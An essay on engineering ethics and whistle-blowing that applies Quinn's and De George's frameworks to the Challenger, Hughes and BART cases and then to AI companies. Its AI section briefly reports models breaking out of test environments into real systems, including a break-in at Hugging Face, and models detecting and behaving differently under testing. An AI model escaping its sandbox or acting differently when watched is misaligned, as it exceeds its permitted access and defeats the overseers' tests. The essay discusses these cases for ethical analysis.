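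This case easily fits Quinn's definition, but De George's requirement of serious public harm is harder to apply. A chip with a bad seal might work until moisture corroded it, so nobody could show that any particular chip would get someone killed. Goodearl and Ibarra could prove fraud. If De George requires a specific, predictable injury, they had no right to report a company that was faking safety tests on missile parts, which can't be correct. It makes more sense to count a serious risk as harm. Quinn also lists the fraudulent use of tax dollars among the things that lead people to blow the whistle, so he seems to accept that the wrong need not be physically dangerous.

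### BART and the board member

In *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, Stephen Unger describes how three engineers at BART, a commuter rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area, came to distrust its automatic train control. Holger Hjortsvang and Max Blankenzee thought that the contractor, Westinghouse, was developing the control system badly, and Robert Bruder saw sloppy installation and testing. Their managers ignored their reports or told them not to make trouble. In November 1971 the engineers took written material in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix raised the matter, but a large majority of the board rejected it. Management identified his sources and fired all three in 1972.

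On October 2, 1972, three weeks after BART opened to passengers, a short circuit corrupted a speed command, and a train sped up when it should have slowed down. It crashed at the Fremont station, injuring a few people. A panel of senior engineers, reporting to the California Senate, then found the engineering of the train control below standard. That finding is better evidence that the whistleblowers had been right than the crash is, because one crash doesn't prove that they had found this particular fault.

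It isn't obvious that telling a board member counts as whistle-blowing. Quinn introduces the subject by asking whether an employee should go outside the organization, but his definition requires only an unauthorized disclosure. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* settles the point by including disclosures to insiders whom the employee has no authority to contact. Bruder had also clearly gone outside the organization when he phoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers before the board met.

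De George says that an employee should try internal channels, including the board of directors if necessary, before going public. So the three engineers lost their jobs largely for doing what his test requires. Raising a concern through each level of management also gives the company time to identify the critic and perhaps cut off access to the evidence that would persuade an outsider. De George's conditions protect companies from hasty accusations, but employees take these risks when they follow them.

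The engineers sued. In January 1975 the IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, filed a brief arguing that an employer breaks an implied term of the employment contract by firing an engineer for a genuine effort to protect public safety. Shortly afterward the engineers settled for a reported $75,000, so the court did not rule on the argument. In 1978 the IEEE set up a procedure to help members whose employers had punished them for following its code of ethics. A code can also be used against engineers. Some officers of the California society accused its local chapter of unethical conduct for looking into BART, citing a rule against criticizing other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter.

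### Is whistle-blowing disloyal?

Quinn describes three common reactions to people who blow the whistle purely to protect the public. One, which is usual among companies, is that whistle-blowers do harm by bringing bad publicity and making it harder for everyone to work together. On this view, decisions are management's job, and if managers get them wrong, the board can replace them and the victims can sue. Quinn answers that this is too cavalier about people getting hurt, since money is a poor substitute for a life. His reply answers the point about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that loyalty is irrelevant. De George's requirement to try internal channels first is probably best understood as a duty of loyalty to the company.

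Another reaction is that whistle-blowing is a sign the organization has failed. The company loses its reputation, managers may lose their careers, and the whistle-blower usually suffers retaliation, so channels that resolve concerns early would be better. Quinn agrees but thinks this is hard to achieve. He cites Robert Spitzer, who blames a shift from firm principles to utilitarian weighing, in which managers stop asking whether they should do something and ask how much of it they can get away with. Spitzer wants companies to return to principles.

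The Challenger case supports Spitzer up to a point. NASA had a good principle, that contractors must show a launch is safe, and its managers dropped it when it became inconvenient. But honestly weighing a short delay against seven lives would also have stopped the launch, so utilitarian thinking doesn't seem to be the main cause. Better channels for raising concerns also have limits. NASA changed its launch process so that contractors' objections would reach decision-makers, but when the shuttle Columbia broke up 17 years later, investigators again blamed barriers to communication and the stifling of dissent.

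The last reaction is that blowing the whistle can be a moral duty. Quinn lists nine clauses of the Code that could justify it, including 1.04, which requires engineers to disclose dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities". The Code doesn't specify how certain an engineer must be or how much personal sacrifice is too much to ask. De George's conditions address certainty but not sacrifice.

### Too little time, too little proof

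Quinn's best objection to De George is the case of a nuclear power plant that is about to melt down. An engineer has told his manager, but there isn't time to lobby everyone in the company. A call to a television station would at least let people get away. Quinn asks whether the engineer isn't still obliged to speak, though he hasn't tried every channel inside the company. The problem is worse than that, because De George's rules don't even give him a right to make the call.

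The obvious fix is to require engineers to use only the internal channels that time allows. The Code already has a similar exception in clause 6.13, under which engineers should report serious violations to the authorities when consulting the people involved would be impossible, counterproductive or dangerous. An exception for lack of time would have mattered on the night before the Challenger launch, when the teleconference ended about ten hours before the scheduled liftoff. It would not excuse an engineer who skipped the internal channels just because they were unpleasant.

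Other critics object to the demand for convincing documents because an outside body may be better able to collect evidence once somebody has told it where to look. The Hughes Aircraft case supports this, since Goodearl and Ibarra copied the decisive records only after they had contacted investigators. An engineer who lacks proof has good reason not to accuse a company on television, but much less reason not to call an inspector who can check the facts before anyone's reputation suffers.

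The documents should also only have to persuade a neutral outsider that the risk is too high to accept. If De George wants proof that the harm *will* happen, he repeats NASA's mistake. On the teleconference, NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, and he couldn't. He had photographs of worse damage after a cold launch, but gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them didn't. Boisjoly could probably have persuaded a neutral outsider that the risk was too high.

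### What the families pay

Some of De George's critics think that answering yes to his first three questions should be enough to create a duty, and that people should sacrifice their own good and their families' for society. Others think that even five yes answers are not enough, because an engineer also has obligations to family. Quinn gives the second group a good argument. The engineer has already taken a risk by warning management, and the managers chose to cover up the problem, so it is a lot to ask an innocent person to give up a career for strangers. When asked for his advice to others, the whistle-blower Al Ripskis said, "Forget it!" Quinn contrasts him with Carlos Bell, another whistle-blower, who accuses engineers of leaving moral responsibility to their superiors while they build up their pensions.

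In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly concludes from research that organizations punish everyone who blows the whistle outside the organization. The famous cases may exaggerate how common punishment is, because textbooks rarely include quiet successes. Protection also varies. Thiokol demoted Boisjoly's colleague Allan McDonald for his testimony, but members of Congress threatened the company's future contracts. Michigan Public reports that Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joints. Boisjoly, writing not long after the events, insisted that McDonald had only got his old job back and was not leading the redesign.

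None of De George's five questions covers the harm that speaking out could do to the engineer and the people who depend on her. The class exercise *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)* makes up for this by considering the questions alongside Goodearl's responsibilities to her subordinates and family. Such harm should affect how much we demand of someone, but it can't cancel every duty. An engineer should report a likely meltdown even if doing so puts a promotion at risk, but she might not have to let her family lose their home for a small chance of preventing a modest fraud. When the harm would be very great, people should still have the right to speak, and those who do deserve more credit because nobody could have required it of them.

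### Does a bad motive make it wrong?

Before discussing De George, Quinn takes up Marcia Miceli and Janet Near's suggestion that we consider whistle-blowers' motives before deciding whether they acted morally. He proposes asking whether they wanted to help or harm others. His main example is an employee who has known about a dangerous product for years and reports it only after the company denies him a raise. Another is someone who took part in a cover-up and names the other guilty parties when he is about to be caught.

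These people don't deserve much praise. But if the product is a heater that catches fire, the resentful employee's report gets it off the market just as fast as a well-meaning colleague's would, and it would be absurd to tell him to keep quiet until his motives improved. His fault was saying nothing for years. Sanders (2013), in *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report (Digest Summary)*, allows for this when she writes that a morally ambiguous person can blow the whistle in a morally admirable way. Quinn doesn't separate how good the person is from whether the disclosure was right. De George's questions are better on this point because they don't mention motive.

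Motive still matters when judging a whistleblower's evidence, because someone who wants revenge may exaggerate. At the criminal trial, Hughes's lawyers repeatedly attacked Goodearl and Ibarra's credibility and claimed that they had distorted most of the incidents. Such attacks are another reason to collect documents, since a photocopied record of a failed test proves the same thing whatever the motive of the person who copied it.

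### Michael Davis and complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis disputes De George's premise that the duty to blow the whistle is a duty to prevent harm to others. He raises three objections. We don't usually require people to make great sacrifices to rescue strangers, yet whistle-blowers often make such sacrifices. Many well-known whistle-blowers revealed wrongs that threatened no serious physical harm. And whistle-blowers often fail to prevent the harm, or speak up after it has already happened.

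Davis instead bases the duty on complicity. He holds that employees must reveal what they know when they are justified in believing that their organization is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent. Oxford University Press presents this as a view about the distribution of guilt. Davis's view makes the heavy sacrifice of whistleblowing easier to accept, since we expect people to give up more to avoid doing wrong themselves than to stop wrongs by others. It also removes the difficulty about harm in the Hughes case. Goodearl helped run the area that was passing bad chips, so by staying quiet she would have been helping with the fraud, whether or not a missile ever failed.

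Davis uses Boisjoly's testimony to test his theory, and the details fit well. In February 1986 Boisjoly realized that managers at NASA and Thiokol had been relying on him to explain how the joints worked, which made them sound knowledgeable while they told investigators less than the whole truth. His expertise was helping to mislead the Commission, which gave him a reason to speak even if no shuttle ever flew again. But Davis is too quick to use this case against De George, because the shuttle program was going to continue and Boisjoly wanted the facts out so that engineers could fix the boosters, which is an ordinary case of preventing harm.

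Davis's theory is less convincing when applied to the night before the launch. Boisjoly thought that his managers had made a bad decision under pressure, but he accepted that it was theirs to make. If he did not believe they were doing something seriously *wrong*, the theory gives him no duty to go further, although seven lives were at stake. It also imposes no duty on people whose work plays no part in the wrong. An engineer who learns by chance that another company's reactor is about to melt down is not complicit in anything, but she should obviously still call someone.

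## What this asks of engineers who build AI systems

None of Quinn's worked cases involves AI. His main discussion of it in the sixth edition comes in the next chapter, in section 10.2.4, where he lists questions that Richard Epstein wants people to discuss before anyone builds intelligent robots. One is whether it is acceptable to work on such a machine "if we cannot be sure that the machine's actions will be benevolent". Another is how to keep malevolent people from misusing it. Quinn includes a class exercise on a similar theme, about a program that plans terrorist acts.

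Quinn leaves the question about benevolence open. He instead works through Michael LaChat's argument about a "personal AI", a machine conscious of its own existence. On Kant's principle, scientists who built one to advance knowledge would be treating it merely as a means, and owning it would be exploitation. LaChat concedes that this assumes a conscious machine deserves the moral status of a human being, which it may not if it lacks free will. His argument concerns wrongs to the machine, whereas Epstein asked what the machine might do to people. Quinn adds that most AI researchers thought the prospect remote, and cites a panel of experts who met in February 2009 and doubted that superhuman machines would arrive soon.

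That view is now dated. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI could soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The publisher says the ninth edition of Quinn's book covers generative AI and ChatGPT, but its description doesn't link them to the chapter on professional ethics. Applying his method to an AI company therefore goes beyond anything in the sixth edition.

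### Approving a model before the tests are finished

Suppose Dana, an engineer at an AI company, must approve a new model before its release. Her team planned 500 test runs in which the model works alone for hours with internet access. The team has finished 250 and seen no serious failures. A rival is about to launch, so her manager wants her approval today. The draft safety report describes the model as "extensively tested" for this kind of work.

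Such tests matter. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments into real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Companies sometimes wait, as OpenAI did when it delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

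Following Quinn's three steps, Dana might pick the principles of taking responsibility, disclosing information and respecting the rights of others. Clause 1.03 of the Code allows her to approve software only if she has a "well-founded belief that it is safe" and it passes appropriate tests. Her 250 clean runs are some evidence of safety, but if the model does something dangerous once in every 500 runs on average, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 250 would show nothing. Even the full 500 would miss it 37 percent of the time, so she also has to ask whether the plan itself was good enough.

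Clause 3.10 requires adequate testing. The test plan is probably Dana's best guide to what is adequate, assuming her team wrote it before anyone was worrying about the rival. She could shorten it for a good technical reason, but not because of a competitor's launch date. Clause 6.07 rules out misleading claims about software as well as false ones. "Extensively tested" is arguably true of 250 long runs, but readers would assume that the company had finished testing. Dana can avoid misleading them by printing the numbers.

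The other two clauses are 1.04, which requires her to disclose potential dangers to the appropriate people, and 2.05, which requires her to keep her employer's secrets where this is consistent with the public interest. For now, she can satisfy both by telling whoever has the power to stop the launch. If management released the model over her objection, the clauses would start to conflict and she would face De George's questions about going further.

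So Dana clearly shouldn't approve the release. But if the evidence is good for the model as a chatbot and thin only for long unsupervised work, she could approve the chatbot and hold back the rest, which would be better than a flat no.

Her manager might reply that some faults appear only when millions of people use a product, so a company learns more by releasing early and fixing what goes wrong. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment". David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes an essay in which he objects that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Early release is compatible with clause 1.03 when the likely failures are small and the company can withdraw the model, but it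 is much harder to defend when one failure could do irreversible damage.

### Learned behavior and borrowed code

Clause 1.03 also requires that software meet its specifications. The Therac-25's engineers could have written down what the program should do when an operator corrected an entry. A language model learns its behavior from data, and nobody can list the right response to every request. Companies can write general rules for how a model should behave, but researchers have no reliable way to make the model follow them. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

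Engineers therefore have to rely more on testing, but Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Nolan reports, says that models now detect when someone is testing them. A clean result is weaker evidence if the model might behave differently in use. Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently during tests, but engineers had to write the software that made them cheat, whereas a learned system could do so without anyone intending it.

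The ACM's general code of 2018 fits these systems better than the older Software Engineering Code does. Its principle 2.5 calls for extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its operators must reassess them frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed", so Dana's approval is never final. The rule gives less guidance on how much risk is too much, and frequent checks protect people only if someone is prepared to switch the system off.

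Clause 1.01 makes engineers fully responsible for their "own work", which is hard to define when an AI model writes most of the code. If an engineer's own work were only what she typed, she would be responsible for very little. In Quinn's view, only people bear moral responsibility, so the model can't be responsible for the rest. It makes more sense for her work to include whatever she directs, reviews or accepts.

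Quinn's principle about taking responsibility for those you supervise is a fair guide to overseeing code written by AI, but supervision has limits. If a model let an engineer ship ten times as much code as she used to write, she couldn't read all of it with the same care. Her main responsibility would be to decide which parts a person must read, and to refuse to ship those parts until someone has read them.

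### Judging safety while holding stock

Almost everyone at an AI company has a conflict of interest that clause 4.05 would require them to disclose. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, an employee who owns one millionth of the company holds $1.5 million in stock. If Dana holds that much and a delay would lower the share price by 5 percent, declining to approve the release would cost her $75,000.

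Stock makes her more careful if she has to hold it for ten years, because a disaster would ruin the company. But if she can sell next spring, she mostly needs nothing to go wrong before then.

Disclosure alone doesn't achieve much here, since everybody already assumes staff own stock. A safety report would be more useful if it stated whether the people who approved a release can sell their shares soon afterwards. Better still, the company could pay its safety testers in cash, or require approval from an outside evaluator who owns no shares. A company can decide how to pay its testers before they start, whereas Professor Smith already had her 10 percent stake when Sam Shaw phoned.

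Critics of the labs can have financial stakes too. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bad publicity for Anthropic might help OpenAI. He criticized both companies, though, and disclosed the holding, which the clause requires.

### Who has legal protection?

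Quinn describes two federal laws that protect whistle-blowers. The False Claims Act, passed in 1863 when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of the money recovered. The Hughes whistle-blowers received their $891,000 this way. Since 1986, the act has also protected employees from retaliation. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees.

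Neither law helps Dana much. She works for a private company, and releasing a model early is not a fraud on the government, although lying to a federal customer about the tests might be. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. This order of steps is close to De George's.

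California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, meets part of this demand. It protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

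Dana's job would put her in the protected group, but a colleague who trains the model might fall outside it. Neither could rely on these provisions after calling a newspaper. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would extend to dangers that break no existing law. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act.

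### Resignation or whistle-blowing?

People have been leaving AI companies over safety for years. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks, and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2026). Two departures in autumn 2026 drew far more attention.

Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X in September, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Neither company commented immediately. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning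 superintelligence.

Coxon's departure is better described as a resignation in protest than as whistle-blowing, which by Quinn's definition requires an unauthorized disclosure. He released no documents, and he told Axios that he feared Anthropic would compromise safety to keep up with competitors but had not seen it do so. The nearest he came to a disclosure was his claim that executives express more fear in private than to the press.

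Robinson had seen more of the process he was criticizing, having written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3, he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wants releases to have "layers of redundancy" and the kind of slow planning used for nuclear plants, as Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's main charge was about culture, and OpenAI had already disclosed one of his examples, a break-in by its models at the AI company Hugging Face. So this too looks more like protest than whistle-blowing. Under Michael Davis's theory of complicity, someone in that job still has a particular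 reason to speak, because a safety report can make a launch look more careful than it was.

The hardest case to classify is OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

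The public evidence doesn't settle whether Korbak had authorization, as he says, or disclosed something without permission, as OpenAI says. If he was authorized, he was not a whistle-blower in Quinn's sense, and OpenAI punished him for doing his work. If he wasn't, it remains unclear whether he had tried approved channels first. Either way, the case shows that an outside evaluator is of limited use if employees aren't sure what they may tell it. A company could avoid much of this problem by writing down in advance what evaluators may see and who may talk to them.

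The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* found a safer way to speak than resigning or leaking information. A company can't easily punish hundreds of its own employees, particularly when OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic have signed too. McFarland had roughly this in mind when he argued that engineers should act as a group. But the signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, which committed their own employers to nothing. One signatory, John Schulman, wrote that he would also like the labs to start designing such tools voluntarily.

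### Evidence about something that hasn't happened

In his questions, De George assumes that managers deny or ignore the danger. Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers' warning, but senior people at AI companies often agree that the danger is real and continue because they expect less careful rivals to overtake them. Reporting the danger to a manager, or even the board, achieves little when they already accept that it exists.

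His question about documented evidence is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) takes the warnings seriously but calls them "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate. It is close to the typical machine learning researcher's answer to a 2022 survey question about losing control of advanced AI, but the survey answers were guesses too. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classes Coxon's warning as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm has occurred.

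Evidence need only show that a risk is too high to accept, and a real 10 percent chance of extinction obviously is. People dispute whether the figure is right, and no memo from inside a company could prove that to a neutral outsider. Documents can prove narrower things, such as that a model got out of its test environment or that a company skipped half its planned runs. An engineer who wants outsiders to act should probably start with facts like these and leave the forecast for later, because these facts would matter even to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is close to zero.

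De George also asks whether going public would help to prevent the harm. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81* how public attention to AI risk surged and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. But this attention does not show that the harm was prevented, and Anthropic still held its initial public offering in November. Even if a warning stopped one company, its rivals might carry on.

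An engineer at one company can therefore seldom be reasonably sure that speaking out will prevent the harm, so De George's test gives her at most a right to speak, not a duty. This seems backwards, because it gives people weaker duties about the largest dangers. One could repair the test by counting small chances of preventing harm. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people. But nobody can measure a change that small, and an engineer could use the same arithmetic to justify keeping quiet and staying at the company to influence it from within. The arithmetic is a reason to take the question seriously, but it is too weak to support a duty that might end someone's career.

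### Should safety-minded engineers leave?

Coxon called on other employees of AI companies to follow his lead, according to Nolan. Clause 6.10 of the Code supports his call, since it requires engineers to avoid associations with organizations that are in conflict with the Code. The clause would be easy to apply to a company that routinely released models over its own testers' objections, but it is harder to apply to one that only sometimes delays a launch.

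Leaving deprives a company of skilled labor and of the reassurance that careful people work there. It also frees the person to speak. But the company may hire someone less careful, and the person who left can no longer refuse to approve a bad release or see the evidence that would justify a complaint. Goodearl and Ibarra could copy the records of failed tests because they still worked in the building.

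Companies make a similar case for staying, arguing that someone will build the technology anyway and it had better be them. Nolan reports that Coxon described Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first" for this reason. But employees of several companies can each believe that theirs is the responsible one, and they can't all be right. If they all keep working for that reason, they create the race they use to justify their work.

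Whether an engineer should stay or leave should depend a good deal on the job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic lost little safety work when he left. Dana can stop a release, or at least make management overrule her in writing. That is a good reason to stay as long as her refusals have some effect. She should decide in advance what would show that they no longer have any, such as a launch over her written objection or an edit that removes the number of finished tests from her report. Otherwise she may find a new reason to stay after each launch, especially while her stock is vesting.
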